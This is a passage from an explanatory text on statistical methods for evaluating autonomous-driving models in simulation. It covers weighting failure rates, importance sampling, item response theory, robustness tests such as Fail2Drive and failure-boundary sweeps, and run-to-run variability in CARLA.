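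Weighting by exposure requires data from outside the simulator on how often cars meet each hazard. If a car meets hazard $f$ on average $\lambda_f$ times per mile and collides with probability $p_f$ each time, its expected number of collisions per mile is $\sum_f \lambda_f p_f$. The weight for each hazard is $\lambda_f$ divided by the sum of the rates for all hazards. In the invented example, drivers meet 90 work zones for every 5 jaywalkers and 5 hidden pedestrians, so these weights favour TFv6.

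Even with accurate exposure data, this calculation would not give a real collision rate from Safe2Drive unless the scenarios in each family were also typical. Most real work zones only require a driver to slow down, so 36% is far too high an estimate of the collision rate in them. The suite also has no family for ordinary driving, so it gives no weight to the situations in which most crashes may occur. Liu and colleagues at the University of Michigan cite a study in which more than 90% of autonomous-vehicle crashes happened without unusual road conditions or dangerous behaviour beforehand.

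A collision rate counts hitting a barrel the same as hitting a child, so severity matters too. If $s_f$ is the average harm of a collision in family $f$, the expected harm per mile is $\sum_f \lambda_f p_f s_f$. If a collision in either pedestrian family does ten times as much harm as one in a work zone, the effective weight of work zones under the invented exposure figures falls from 90% to 47%, and SimLingo again has the lower expected harm. The models have equal expected harm when the ratio is 4.2. The result therefore depends on a judgement about harm, which a report should state openly. A fixed ratio is also crude, because some collisions in work zones involve people.

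A model's failure rate in its worst scenario family is useful to regulators, because a good average doesn't excuse a model that regularly hits pedestrians. Both models do worst in the jaywalking scenarios. But the highest of several noisy rates is partly due to bad luck. If a model's true failure rate were 50% in three families and it drove ten runs in each, its worst measured rate would be about 63% on average. This overestimate grows with the number of families, so a worst-family comparison needs enough runs in every family and the same families for each model.

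Liu and colleagues use a strict version of this rule in their licence-style test. A car that fails any sampled case of a skill, such as avoiding a vehicle that cuts in, isn't certified for that skill, however well it does elsewhere. They sort the cases into five risk levels, which in the cut-in test depend on how hard the car would have to brake. They leave out trivial cases and cases where a crash is unavoidable, and sample the rest more densely where the risk is higher, because passing a hard case is weaker evidence about similar cases than passing an easy one.

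All five calculations use the same few counts, so a paper that publishes the number of runs and failures in each family, as Sahu and colleagues do, lets readers apply their own weights. Publishing the turning point too would show how far those weights must differ from the suite's mix before the conclusion changes.

### How precise is a weighted rate?

Weights also affect how much chance there is in the result. If the runs are independent and we treat the weights as fixed, the variance of a weighted failure rate is

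$$\operatorname{Var}(\hat P) = \sum_f w_f^2\,\frac{p_f(1-p_f)}{n_f}$$

and its square root is the standard error, the typical size of the random error. For TFv6's pooled collision rate, the standard error is 4.8 percentage points. For the rate with equal family weights, it is 6.7 points, although the runs are exactly the same. Two thirds of the weight now rests on 25 runs. The ten jaywalking runs alone contribute 52% of the variance, and the 75 work-zone runs contribute 8%.

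Someone planning the test can choose the number of runs in each family to make this variance as small as possible. One more run in family $f$ reduces the variance by roughly $w_f^2 p_f(1-p_f)/n_f^2$. If this reduction is larger in one family than in another, moving a run to that family improves the estimate. At the best allocation it is equal in all of them, which gives

$$n_f \propto w_f \sqrt{p_f(1-p_f)}$$

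If the scenario families are weighted equally, the split of 100 runs that estimates TFv6's combined failure rate most precisely is about 34 work zones, 32 jaywalking scenarios and 34 scenarios with hidden road users. The standard error of that estimate would be 4.8 percentage points. If the runs were split in Safe2Drive's actual proportions, the same precision would take about 196 runs.

The formula depends on the failure rates, which are unknown before the test, but rough estimates are usually enough. The square root is 0.50 for a failure rate of 50% and 0.46 for 30% or 70%, so when all the rates are in that range, allocating runs in proportion to the weights is nearly optimal. A small pilot test is useful when some families have much lower rates. At 1% the square root is only 0.10, so a family with that rate needs about a fifth as many runs as an equally weighted family with a 50% rate.

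The best allocation isn't exactly the same for every model, but all models need to drive the same scenarios, so a sensible plan uses one allocation that works reasonably well for each. The suite also needs enough distinct scenarios in the small families. Running the same ten jaywalking scenarios three times gives 30 runs, but these provide less information about jaywalking in general than 30 different scenarios would.

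### Rare failures and importance sampling

Allocating runs well isn't enough when failures are very rare, as they are in simulated everyday traffic. To estimate a failure rate $p$ with a relative error $r$, simple repetition takes about $(1-p)/(p\,r^2)$ runs. If a model crashes once in 50,000 drives, estimating that rate with a relative error of 10% takes about 5 million drives.

Importance sampling, the method behind the Michigan researchers' crash-rate test, reduces the number of drives needed by making dangerous situations more frequent and correcting for it afterwards. Suppose a dangerous cut-in happens in one drive out of 10,000, and a model crashes in 20% of those drives and in no others. Its true crash rate is 1 in 50,000. The tester changes the simulation so that the cut-in happens in half of the drives, and gives each crash the weight $0.0001/0.5 = 0.0002$, the real frequency divided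 by the test frequency. In 1,000 drives there are about 500 cut-ins and 100 crashes. The estimated rate is $100 \times 0.0002 / 1{,}000$, or 0.00002, which is 1 in 50,000. These 1,000 drives give about the same precision as 5 million drives with cut-ins at their real frequency.

In general, if $P(x)$ is the probability of a traffic situation $x$ in real driving and $q(x)$ its probability in the test, the estimate from $n$ drives is

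$$\hat P = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \frac{P(x_i)}{q(x_i)}\, c_i$$

where $c_i$ is 1 if drive $i$ ended in a crash and 0 otherwise. This is exposure weighting applied to single drives instead of whole families. The ratio $P/q$ restores the real-world weights, so the tester can spend most of the runs on dangerous situations.

Liu and colleagues apply the method to traffic with many vehicles. At each time step, for every vehicle near the ego vehicle, their simulator multiplies the probability of each possible action by the chance that it would lead to a crash, then adds up the results. It makes the dangerous actions of the vehicle with the highest total more likely, while all the others drive naturally. The weight of a drive is the product, over all its time steps, of each action's natural probability divided by its probability in the test.

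The correction depends on an accurate estimate of real traffic. Liu and colleagues base theirs on recordings of human drivers, which contain too few crashes to show how often each kind should occur. They therefore let simulated drivers make mistakes. At each step, a vehicle has a small chance of ignoring one of its six nearest neighbours for a while. Over several rounds, they adjust how often each kind of mistake happens until the mix of crash types in the simulation is close to the mix in real crash statistics.

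The method is less reliable for failures that its designers didn't anticipate. In the example above, ordinary drives without a cut-in happen only half as often in the test as in reality, so each has a weight of about 2. If the model crashed in one of them, the estimated crash rate would rise about a hundredfold, from 0.00002 to 0.002. The estimate would still be correct on average over many repetitions of the test, because such crashes would rarely happen. But a single test of 1,000 drives would usually miss them and occasionally greatly overestimate how often they happen.

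Liu and colleagues use a model of human driving in place of the car under test to judge which actions are dangerous, so the test finds situations that are dangerous for a human-like driver. After the same number of drives, the failure rate estimate would be much less certain for a learned model that crashes in odd places, such as on an empty road, than for one that makes human mistakes. A comparison should report an interval for each model and show how much of each estimate comes from the few drives with the largest weights.

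### Estimating ability and difficulty together

So far, people have chosen how much weight each kind of scenario gets. KE:SAI argues that a plain average rests on hidden assumptions about how important and how difficult each task is, so a model's rank can depend on what the benchmark happens to contain. The group is exploring an alternative called item response theory, a method used in testing people. It estimates each model's ability and each scenario's difficulty from the same table of results, much as an exam board might when comparing candidates who sat different papers.

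In the widely used two-parameter version, the probability that model $j$ passes scenario $i$ is

$$P(\text{pass}) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-a_i(\theta_j - b_i)}}$$

Here $\theta_j$ is the model's ability and $b_i$ is the scenario's difficulty. A model whose ability equals the difficulty passes half the time. The discrimination $a_i$ measures how sharply the scenario separates stronger models from weaker ones. Software searches for the abilities, difficulties and discriminations that make the observed passes and failures most probable.

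A simulation in *The Scaling Law of Evaluation Failure* (Kang, 2026) includes a very safe driving system with an ability of 2.0 and a mediocre one with an ability of −0.3. Its easiest setting is a sunny suburb with a difficulty of −1.5, and its hardest is a snowy intersection with a difficulty of 1.0. If the discrimination is 1 in both settings, the formula gives these chances of passing.

| | Sunny suburb | Snowy intersection |
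|---|---|---|
| Safe system | 97% | 73% |
| Mediocre system | 77% | 21% |

The safe system is far better in both places. But if its developers test it only at the snowy intersection, and the mediocre system's developers test theirs only in the suburb, the mediocre system has the higher pass rate, 77% to 73%. A plain average doesn't account for the difference in difficulty, but item response theory can if enough other systems drove in both places to show that the intersection is harder.

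Kang simulated ten systems in six environments, with results for only 60% of the combinations. The safest system drove in the three hardest environments and a mediocre one in the three easiest. Ranking the systems by their average results put the safest one second, and the rank correlation with their true abilities was 0.916, where 1 is a perfect ranking. Item response theory recovered the true ranking exactly. But Kang generated the results with the same formula that the method fits, so the simulation shows how well the method works when its assumptions hold, but not whether real driving results satisfy them. Kang also notes that the method needs systems to share some environments, and can still go wrong if the missing results follow a pattern that the formula doesn't describe.

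When every model drives every scenario, much of this advantage disappears. The simplest version of the theory, the Rasch model, gives all scenarios the same discrimination. Stanford AIMS Lab's textbook chapter *Models* explains that the number of passes then contains all the information in the data about a model's ability, so the Rasch model ranks models in the same order as their pass rates. *Reliable and Efficient Amortized Model-Based Evaluation* (Truong, Tu and colleagues, 2025) confirmed that the two rankings were identical on a full test set for language models. When the data are complete, the two-parameter version can therefore rank models differently from a plain average only because it gives scenarios different discriminations.

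These discriminations can help distinguish models when most are close to the maximum score. Spagliardi, Silva and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Safety Benchmarking via Item Response Theory*, applied the two-parameter formula to safety tests of language models. On one test, 67 of 77 models gave a safe response more than 95% of the time, yet their estimated abilities ranged from 1.19 to 6.06. The overall rankings still had correlations of at least 0.97 with the plain scores on all six tests.

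The theory also shows which scenarios are worth running. For a model that passes a scenario with probability $P$, the information that one run provides about its ability is

$$I = a^2\,P(1-P)$$

With a discrimination of 1, a scenario that the model passes half the time provides 0.25 units of information, and one that it passes 99% of the time provides 0.01. Spagliardi and colleagues chose each model's next question to maximise this information, and closely reproduced the full rankings with at least 80% fewer questions on most of the tests. A developer of driving models could save simulation time in the same way, but a model that has passed the informative scenarios could still fail a supposedly easy one, which would be the most important result in a safety test.

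### AlpaSim's Policy Capability Score

The AlpaSim competition ranks its entries by such an estimate of ability, called the Policy Capability Score. Gao and colleagues, whose entry scored 2497, describe it as an item-response-theory estimate. The organisers average each entry's scene scores over three runs, then fit the capability scores of all entries together. The pass-or-fail formula above can't apply unchanged because an AlpaSim scene score can be any value from 0 to 1.

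The size of a score has no direct meaning because the zero and unit of the ability scale in item response theory are conventions, like those of degrees Celsius. An entry with 2400 points isn't twice as capable as one with 1200. NVIDIA lets teams compute a ranking on their own computers but warns that the scale of those scores is illustrative and not comparable with the official one.

The winning team's results in the nuPlan track show how the capability score relates to simpler measures. *Guarded Latent TransFuser with a Risk-Aware Decision Layer* describes the team's four entries, all built on a camera model that the organisers had published. The simplest, called "lite", corrects plans that leave the road and keeps a standing car still until the vehicle ahead moves away. The fullest version's additions include a retrained part of the network that keeps the car further from the road edge.

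| Entry | Capability score | Mean scene score | Distance per at-fault incident |
|---|---|---|---|
| Organisers' model, unchanged | 2444 | 0.9205 | 0.83 km |
| Lite version (won the track) | 2573 | 0.9693 | 1.77 km |
| Basic safeguards | 2548 | 0.9711 | 1.96 km |
| Safeguards, road-edge decoder and rules for following | 2552 | 0.9751 | 3.55 km |
| Full version | 2535 | 0.9763 | 2.28 km |

The winning entry has the lowest mean scene score of the team's four entries and the shortest distance between incidents. The entry with the highest mean scene score has the lowest capability score. Item response theory can produce this result if the winner did better in the scenes that best distinguish between entries. Chance is at least as good an explanation, because the four capability scores differ by only 38 points and their 95% intervals are about 300 points wide. The winner's interval probably includes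 2444, the score of the unchanged model, which drove less than half as far per incident as the winner.

NVIDIA's *Taking Alpamayo to New Heights with Driving Foundation Models and Closed-Loop Training*, which announced the challenge, described it as measuring how long models can drive without at-fault incidents. The team's best entry by that measure drove 3.55 km per incident, twice the winner's 1.77 km. That figure is also uncertain, because it probably rests on few incidents. The car drove about 23 metres per scene on average in the team's own validation scenes. If the 1,000 test scenes are similar, one pass through them would include about seven incidents at 3.55 km per incident and about 13 at 1.77 km.

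### Where a single ability misleads

The main objection to using item response theory in a safety comparison is that it weights scenarios by how well they separate models, not by how much harm a failure would do. *Position* (2025), a paper on what AI evaluations assume about capability, points out that two models with the same accuracy can have different estimated abilities if their errors fall on items with different discriminations.

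Suppose two scenarios both have a difficulty of 0. In one, the car has to pass through a narrow gap between parked cars, and the discrimination is 2. In the other, a child runs into the road, and the discrimination is 0.5 because strong and weak models do almost equally well. Model A gets through the gap but hits the child, while Model B scrapes a parked car but stops for the child. Each model passes one of the two scenarios, but the abilities that best fit these results are +0.86 for A and −0.86 for B, so A ranks higher despite hitting the child.

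Likewise, a scenario that every model fails has almost no effect on the ranking because it doesn't distinguish between the models, but the shared failure may still be the most important finding in the suite.

A second problem is that the standard formula gives each model a single ability. In the Rasch model, the stronger of two models has the higher chance of passing every scenario. The Stanford AIMS Lab chapter notes that this assumption fails when one model outranks another on some tasks and trails it on others. This may be true of TFv6 and SimLingo on Safe2Drive, since TFv6 collides less in work zones and SimLingo collides less in the pedestrian families. KE:SAI warns that gains in a combined score can hide weaknesses in individual skills. Estimating a separate ability for each scenario family would avoid the single-ability assumption, but combining the abilities would require choosing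 weights.

The estimates also need many models. *Can We Trust Item Response Theory for AI Evaluation?* (Jiang, Kwon and colleagues, 2026) tested four estimation methods in 18,000 simulated conditions, using difficulties and abilities taken from six language-model benchmarks. The older methods could take too much computation on large benchmarks, and the faster ones could give unreliable rankings when there were few models or when their abilities did not follow a bell curve. The paper accompanying Truong and colleagues' results, *Reliable and Efficient Amortized Model-based Evaluation* (2025), used 172 models, but the two-parameter version still predicted results no better than the Rasch model, probably because there were too few models to estimate the discriminations well.

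Driving-model comparisons usually include two to ten models. With two, as in Safe2Drive, each scenario gives only two pass-or-fail results, far too few to estimate its difficulty and discrimination. A competition has more entries, but many of them may be closely related. For instance, the winning team's four entries share one network with the organisers' baseline. Clusters of related entries are among the conditions that made the estimates unreliable in Jiang and colleagues' simulations. Because the organisers fit all the scores together, adding or removing entries can also change the score of an unchanged entry.

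Item response theory is most useful for a large leaderboard where some models lack results for some scenarios, because a plain average would favor models that weren't tested on the hard ones. For a handful of models that all drove the same suite, a weighted average is easier to check, and its weights can reflect how often each kind of scenario occurs and how much harm a failure could cause.

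## How is a model's robustness to changed conditions measured?

A weighted failure rate describes how a model performs under the suite's mix of conditions. Developers also want to know how much worse it performs when a condition changes, such as the weather or an obstacle's appearance. A model is robust to a change if the change causes few extra failures, so even a model that drives badly can look very robust.

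### Low failure rates and small drops

The numbers in this table are invented.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Failure rate in normal conditions | 80% | 5% |
| Failure rate in changed conditions | 82% | 20% |
| Rise in failures | 2 points | 15 points |
| Share of successes lost | 10% | 16% |

Model A looks more robust on both measures, yet in the changed conditions Model B fails only about a quarter as often.

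A model that already fails often has few successes to lose, so its failure rate has less room to rise when conditions change. Suppose a change turns a share $r$ of a model's successes into failures and leaves its existing failures as they were. A failure rate of $f$ then rises by $r(1-f)$. If $r$ is 30%, a model that normally fails 80% of the time gets 6 percentage points worse, and one that normally fails 5% of the time gets 28.5 points worse, although both lose the same share of their successes. Dividing the increase by the normal success rate gives $r$ for both models. This correction is incomplete because a weak model's few successes probably come from the easiest scenarios, where a change may matter less.

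A driving model whose success rate stays the same under changed conditions can still fail more often than one whose rate drops. *AutoAgent0* (2026) describes a program that checks a driving model's plan before the car follows it and looks for an alternative if the plan seems unsafe. With this program, UniAD succeeded on 69.0% of both normal and changed scenarios. BridgeDrive with the same program fell from 95.3% to 85.3%, but it still failed less than half as often as UniAD on the changed scenarios.

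Someone choosing between two cars should compare their failure rates in the conditions the cars will meet. The drop in performance when conditions change is more useful for diagnosis. A large drop means the model relied on whatever the test designers changed, and it may fail for the same reason in situations that the test suite doesn't include.

### Pairing each scenario with a changed copy

Fail2Drive measures the drop in performance with 100 pairs of short CARLA routes. One route in each pair contains a standard CARLA situation or ordinary driving. The other has the same road, starting points and traffic, but Gerstenecker and colleagues changed one thing, such as replacing a pedestrian with an animal, covering a stop sign with stickers or turning a parked car to an unusual angle. Each model drove all 200 routes three times.

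The table gives success rates. The figures for BridgeDrive and TFv6 come from *AutoAgent0*, which tested newer models, and the rest come from the original study. TCP is an older model with one camera, and Orion is a vision-language model with six cameras.

| Model | Normal | Changed | Drop in points | Share of successes lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BridgeDrive | 95.0% | 75.0% | 20.0 | 21.1% |
| TFv6 | 93.3% | 70.7% | 22.6 | 24.2% |
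| TF++ | 78.5% | 61.1% | 17.4 | 22.2% |
| PlanT 2.0 | 85.0% | 58.0% | 27.0 | 31.8% |
| HiP-AD | 70.7% | 56.7% | 14.0 | 19.8% |
| SimLingo | 79.3% | 55.0% | 24.3 | 30.6% |
| Orion | 52.0% | 46.0% | 6.0 | 11.5% |
| TCP | 39.1% | 31.4% | 7.7 | 19.7% |
| UniAD | 36.3% | 27.6% | 8.7 | 24.0% |

The three models that fail most often also have the three smallest drops in points. The comparison is more informative among the better models, where SimLingo and TF++ score nearly the same on normal routes but TF++ scores six points higher on the changed ones.

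Gerstenecker and colleagues report that success rates fell by an average of 22.8% across the seven models they tested. This is a relative drop; the average drop in percentage points was 15.0. The driving score, which still gives partial credit after a collision, fell by only 8.6% on average.

Relative changes are unstable when the starting value is low. On routes where the car has to steer around an unfamiliar obstacle, UniAD's harmonic mean of driving score and success rate rose by 84.2%, from about 7 to 13 out of 100. Gerstenecker and colleagues therefore based their detailed analysis on the four models that scored above 70 on normal routes: HiP-AD, SimLingo, TF++ and PlanT 2.0.

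For these four, the size of the drop depends heavily on the kind of change. The combined measure fell on average by 7.2% when the car had to slow down for something unfamiliar, by 33.6% when it had to steer around it, and by 53.6% when it needed a behaviour that is rare in CARLA's standard scenarios, such as waiting at a completely blocked road.

The last figure needs careful interpretation because the normal routes for most of these scenarios contain no hazard. In one type of scenario, a wall blocks the road, usually with a life-size picture of a road printed on it, and the normal route is the same road without the wall. All four models' scores fell from about 100 to 0. This shows that they can't handle the wall, which is important, but it measures the difficulty of a new hazard more than the effect of changing a familiar one.

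Pairs are most useful when the change is small, because the cause of a failure is then easier to find. Removing the main warning sign from a construction site reduced TF++'s combined measure from 33 to 0 and SimLingo's from 76 to 56. PlanT 2.0 fell from 100 to 0 when the traffic cones were removed and only the large warning sign remained, although it receives the true position of every object. TF++ apparently depends on the sign and PlanT 2.0 on the cones, and neither reliably goes around a blocked lane without these cues.

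Some drops in performance have little to do with danger. When stop signs were altered, SimLingo committed stop-sign infractions in 33% of scenarios, up from 6%. The car still recognised the signs but stopped further from the line than CARLA's rules allow.

Fail2Drive also tested a version of PDM-Lite that Gerstenecker and colleagues extended to handle the new scenarios, and its success rate fell only from 97.0% to 95.3%. This confirms that nearly all the changed routes are passable, but it is weak evidence of robustness because the programmers knew the changes in advance. The benchmark's rules forbid training on its scenarios for the same reason. In *ROSE-Drive*, Huang, Wang and colleagues (2026) combined a driving model with separate driving skills, which they revised using records of the system's runs. Fail2Drive was one of the suites they used for revision, so they kept another suite,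 Longest6, for testing only.

### Grouping results by weather

It takes fewer resources to run an ordinary scenario suite in several conditions, then group the results by condition. Sahu and colleagues did this with Safe2Drive. The table gives the number of runs in which each event occurred.

| Event | Model | Clear day (34 runs) | Foggy dusk (33 runs) | Stormy night (33 runs) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
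| Hitting a fixed object | SimLingo | 6 | 4 | 16 |
| | TFv6 | 9 | 10 | 7 |
| Leaving the lanes of the route | SimLingo | 6 | 7 | 12 |
| | TFv6 | 8 | 7 | 6 |
| Getting stuck | SimLingo | 6 | 4 | 9 |
| | TFv6 | 11 | 13 | 9 |
| Running a red light | SimLingo | 4 | 0 | 2 |
| | TFv6 | 3 | 0 | 0 |

SimLingo hit fixed objects in 18% of its runs on clear days and 48% on stormy nights. We can attribute the increase to the storm only if the routes were otherwise the same. The three weather groups add up to 100 runs, so each of the 100 scenarios ran in only one type of weather. Sahu and colleagues don't say whether the same road layouts recur in each type. If the layouts differ, the data can't separate the effect of weather from the effect of route.

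As an invented example, suppose SimLingo hits something in 60% of detours and 10% of other layouts, whatever the weather. If 5 of the 34 clear-day routes and 25 of the 33 stormy-night routes were detours, we would expect about 6 collisions on clear days and 16 on stormy nights. These totals match the observed numbers, even though the example assumes weather has no effect. Such an uneven split is unlikely, but a less uneven one could explain part of the increase.

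TFv6 drove the same routes and hit fixed objects slightly less often on stormy nights than on clear days, so the stormy routes weren't harder for every model. They could still have been harder for SimLingo, since the two models have different weaknesses. Seven of the nine runs with a red-light violation took place on clear days. Sahu and colleagues suggest that the models have trouble understanding signals even in good visibility, but the clear-day routes may have had more traffic lights.

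The remedy is to run every layout in every weather. In *WZPlanner*, Sahu, Qian and colleagues (2026) ran 76 work-zone layouts in three weather conditions each, for a total of 228 routes. They compared SimLingo and TF++ with two versions of their own model, BF++, one of which plans its path using LiDAR as well as a camera. The table gives the average driving scores.

| Model | Clear day | Foggy dusk | Stormy night | Change from clear day to stormy night |
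|---|---|---|---|---|
| BF++ with LiDAR | 68.0 | 63.7 | 61.6 | −6.4 |
| BF++ with camera | 65.8 | 64.1 | 59.0 | −6.8 |
| SimLingo | 60.1 | 59.8 | 57.9 | −2.2 |
| TF++ | 25.2 | 26.5 | 26.4 | +1.2 |

SimLingo lost only 2.2 points on stormy nights. This doesn't contradict the Safe2Drive result, because a driving score can stay about the same while one kind of collision becomes more common. But the small drop makes it less likely that stormy nights badly degrade SimLingo's driving in work zones. TF++ has the smallest change in the table, but it is another model that had little room to get worse, since it succeeded on only 1.5% of the routes.

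The scores cover the 211 routes that all four models had completed when the researchers made the comparison. Of these, 180 cover 60 layouts in all three weathers. The other 31 come from 16 layouts with some runs still missing, so the weathers aren't perfectly balanced.

BF++ also offers a test of whether LiDAR protects a model from bad weather, as the Safe2Drive results seemed to suggest. The version with LiDAR scored higher than the version without it in both clear and stormy weather, but its score fell almost as much from clear to stormy weather. However, both versions used a separate LiDAR sensor to control their speed, so neither represents a car with only cameras.

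Comparing a clear day with a stormy night changes both the light and the weather, even when the layouts are identical. In *Robustness Is a Function, Not a Number*, Mallak and Maalouf (2026) separated such factors in a simulator built from recorded drives. They trained small driving networks in one setting, such as dry rural roads on summer days, and then changed one, two or three of five factors: scene, season, weather, time of day and the kind of road user. The changes from rural to urban roads and from day to night each reduced performance by about 31%, and moderate rain reduced it by about 7%.

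The effects didn't add up. Some pairs of changes partly cancelled out, while changing the season and the time of day together was especially harmful. Adding the separate effects of rain and darkness therefore doesn't reliably predict performance on a rainy night. Testing every combination soon requires many simulations, since even two options for each of five factors give 32 settings.

### Sweeping one measured factor

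A pair of scenarios shows whether a change causes failures, but not how large the change has to be. To measure this, Bulat and colleagues used families of scenarios in which one quantity changes in small steps, such as the width of the corridor between two parked cars as it narrows. At each step, they estimated every driving system's commitment (the probability that the car attempts the passage) and competence (the probability that it passes without contact).

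To turn the results at separate widths into a curve, they fitted a logistic function:

$$P(x) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-\beta(x-x^*)}}$$

Here $x$ is the width and $\beta$ measures how sharply behaviour changes. The curve equals one half at $x = x^*$, which Bulat and colleagues call the failure boundary. If $x^*$ is 2.80 metres and $\beta$ is 10 per metre, the system passes cleanly half the time at 2.80 metres, 88% of the time at 3.00 metres and 12% of the time at 2.60 metres.

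To get a 95% interval for the boundary, they repeatedly drew a new random sample from the runs at each width and refitted the curve. When a system failed at every width up to some point and succeeded at every larger one, there was no curve to fit, so they took the midpoint between the last failure and the first success. A system that attempts every width has no commitment boundary.

The table gives the boundaries for the corridor between parked cars, with the 95% intervals from the paper's text. The last column comes from the corridor between a vending machine and street barriers, which every tested system attempted at every width.

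| System | Commitment, parked cars | Competence, parked cars | Competence, barriers |
|---|---|---|---|
| PDM-Lite | 3.14 m | 3.14 m | Not tested |
| TFv6 | 2.82 m (2.59 to 3.06) | 2.84 m (2.59 to 3.14) | 2.69 m |
| TF++ | 2.67 m | 2.79 m | 2.69 m |
| HiP-AD | 2.19 m (1.95 to 2.35) | 2.51 m | 2.85 m |
| BridgeDrive | Attempts every width | 2.90 m | 2.77 m |
| SimLingo | Attempts every width | 3.38 m | 2.44 m |

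TFv6's two boundaries are only 2 centimetres apart, so it mostly attempts corridors that it can get through. It is also cautious, and did not attempt the corridor in 8 of its 24 runs at widths that count as passable. HiP-AD attempts most corridors wider than 2.19 metres but needs 2.51 metres to pass cleanly more than half the time, so it usually touches a car between those widths. This danger zone is much larger for BridgeDrive and SimLingo, because they drive on even when the corridor is completely closed.

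The boundary, where a system has a 50% chance of passing cleanly, marks where its behaviour changes but is far from a safe limit. On the logistic curve, a 95% chance of passing cleanly requires a width of $x^* + \ln(19)/\beta$. In the example with $\beta$ at 10 per metre, that is 29 centimetres wider than the boundary.

Sweeps also show how much a paired test's result depends on the size of the change. If the test compared corridors of 3.64 and 2.70 metres between parked cars, HiP-AD would probably look far more robust than the other learned models in the table. With a narrow corridor of 2.40 metres instead of 2.70, all five would pass cleanly less than half the time, and HiP-AD's advantage would mostly disappear.

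No system is best in every family. HiP-AD gets through the narrowest corridor between parked cars, but of the five learned models it needs the widest corridor between the vending machine and the barriers. SimLingo shows the reverse pattern. The boundary therefore measures how a system handles one kind of corridor, not its general ability to fit through gaps.

The logistic curve also assumes that the success rate rises steadily as the measured factor improves, which isn't always true. In the left turns through oncoming traffic, TFv6, BridgeDrive and SimLingo collided at long gaps as well as short ones. TFv6's competence boundary there was a gap of 2.87 seconds, with an interval from 1.54 to 6.61 seconds, which is too wide to be useful. In the scenario family with a vending machine and two waste bins, TFv6 would not drive past the objects in 20 of 36 runs, including some where they stayed out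 of its lane, yet it passed cleanly every time when they stuck out furthest. For results like these, the success rate at each step is more informative than a single boundary.

### Why comparing drops takes more runs

Asking whether model A is more robust than model B means comparing two drops, and each drop is itself a difference between two rates. The quantity of interest is

$$D = (p_A' - p_A) - (p_B' - p_B)$$

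where $p$ is a failure rate in normal conditions and $p'$ the rate in changed conditions. Every one of the four rates adds random error. *Linear Model and Extensions* (2024), a statistics textbook, gives the variance of such a difference as the sum of the four separate variances. If each rate comes from $n$ independent runs and is close to 50%, the variance is $4 \times 0.25/n$. Comparing the two models in one condition involves only two rates, with a variance of $2 \times 0.25/n$.

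For a standard error of 5 percentage points, comparing the models in one condition takes 200 runs per model, or 400 in total. Comparing their drops takes 400 runs for each of the four rates, or 1,600 in total. *Utilising high-dimensional data in randomised clinical trials* (2023) derives the same factor of four for medical trials that ask whether a treatment works better in one group of patients than in another. The factor is four when the two groups are equally large and higher when they are not.

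The difference between two drops is often smaller than the difference between two failure rates, which makes it even harder to detect. *Hypothesizing an effect size by considering individual variation* (2026) calculates that detecting an effect half as large with twice the standard error takes 16 times the sample. In the driving example, that would be 6,400 runs.

In results from Safe2Drive, a small suite, SimLingo's rate of hitting fixed objects on stormy nights was 27 percentage points higher than TFv6's, with a standard error of about 11 points if we treat the runs as independent. From clear days to stormy nights, SimLingo's rate rose by 31 points and TFv6's fell by 5. The difference between these changes is 36 points, with a standard error of about 15.

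Pairing reduces the number of runs needed, because some of the luck affects both copies of a scenario equally. If a model tends to fail both versions of the same routes, the correlation $\rho$ between the two results is positive, and the variance of its drop over $n$ pairs is

$$\frac{\sigma^2 + \sigma'^2 - 2\rho\,\sigma\sigma'}{n}$$

where $\sigma$ and $\sigma'$ are the standard deviations of single results on the normal and changed copies. The gain is limited for a model that rarely fails on normal routes. BridgeDrive failed 5% of Fail2Drive's normal routes and 25% of the changed ones. Even if it also failed the changed copy of every route that it failed in normal form, the correlation would be only 0.40, and pairing would remove about a third of the variance.

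Fail2Drive is too small to show which of two models is more robust when their success rates drop by similar amounts. BridgeDrive lost 20.0 points and TFv6 lost 22.6, but the standard error of that 2.6-point difference is about 4 points if each success rate rests on 300 independent runs.

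## How much do results vary when the same test is repeated?

Fail2Drive runs each model three times on each of 100 routes. The 300 runs count as independent results only if a repeat gives as much information as a new route would, which depends on why repeats differ. A simulator may not reproduce a run exactly, a new traffic seed changes what other road users do, and some models make random choices while driving. Retraining a model with a different training seed also produces a slightly different driver.

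### The simulator itself

Bulat and colleagues ran one scenario variant in CARLA five times with the same traffic seed, using exactly the same command for two of the runs. The runs had two different outcomes, with driving scores of 53.7 and 32.2. They matched exactly until a collision, after which the simulated physics diverged.

Chance, Ghobrial and colleagues (2021) explain in *On Determinism of Game Engines used for Simulation-based Autonomous Vehicle Verification* how repeated runs can give different results without any deliberate randomness. A game engine splits its work among processor cores and the graphics card, and the pieces can finish in a different order on each run. Because computers round results, adding the same numbers in a different order can change the last digit of the sum. In a collision, a tiny difference in position can make objects bounce differently.

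Chance and colleagues repeated CARLA scenes in which the cars and pedestrians had fixed actions. Under some conditions, the paths of the cars and pedestrians deviated from the average by up to 59 centimetres. That is about three times the 19 centimetres by which a vending machine's intrusion into the lane grew over the whole of Bulat and colleagues' test. Chance and colleagues considered a deviation of up to 1 centimetre acceptable, and their simulations stayed within that limit only when the computer ran at 75% load or less and the simulation stopped at the first collision.

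The car crashed in all five of Bulat and colleagues' runs, which differed only in what happened afterward. Those later events affect the driving score, because the car can still complete more of the route or commit more infractions. A measure of only whether the car crashed would have given the same result every time.

A model can also pass a scenario on one run and fail it on the next, although nothing has changed. Software testers call such a test flaky. *Detecting and Mitigating Flakiness in REST API Fuzzing* (2026) cites a study in which a third of the driving scenarios run in CARLA were potentially flaky, with causes including bugs and the rendering engine. According to *Simulator Ensembles for Trustworthy Autonomous Driving Systems Testing* (2025), researchers have proposed few remedies beyond discarding such tests. Discarding them could bias a comparison of driving models. A scenario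 can be flaky because the car only just gets through, and such borderline scenarios may be the ones that separate good models from slightly better ones.

Results can also vary in simulators that don't use a game engine. Sagmeister, Kounatidis and colleagues (2024), in *Analyzing the Impact of Simulation Fidelity on the Evaluation of Autonomous Driving Motion Control*, simulated a lap of the Monza racetrack 30 times with identical settings. The software only had to follow a recorded path, yet the car's largest sideways error changed from run to run. One cause was that the software's parts ran as separate programs that didn't wait for each other, so small differences in computing time changed the result. The other was that the steering calculation doesn't always return the same answer.

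Sagmeister and colleagues also ran the lap without random errors in the simulated sensors. This reduced the standard deviation by a factor of 2.8, leaving about an eighth of the variance. Fixing the random seed can make sensor noise repeatable but can't control the timing of separate programs.

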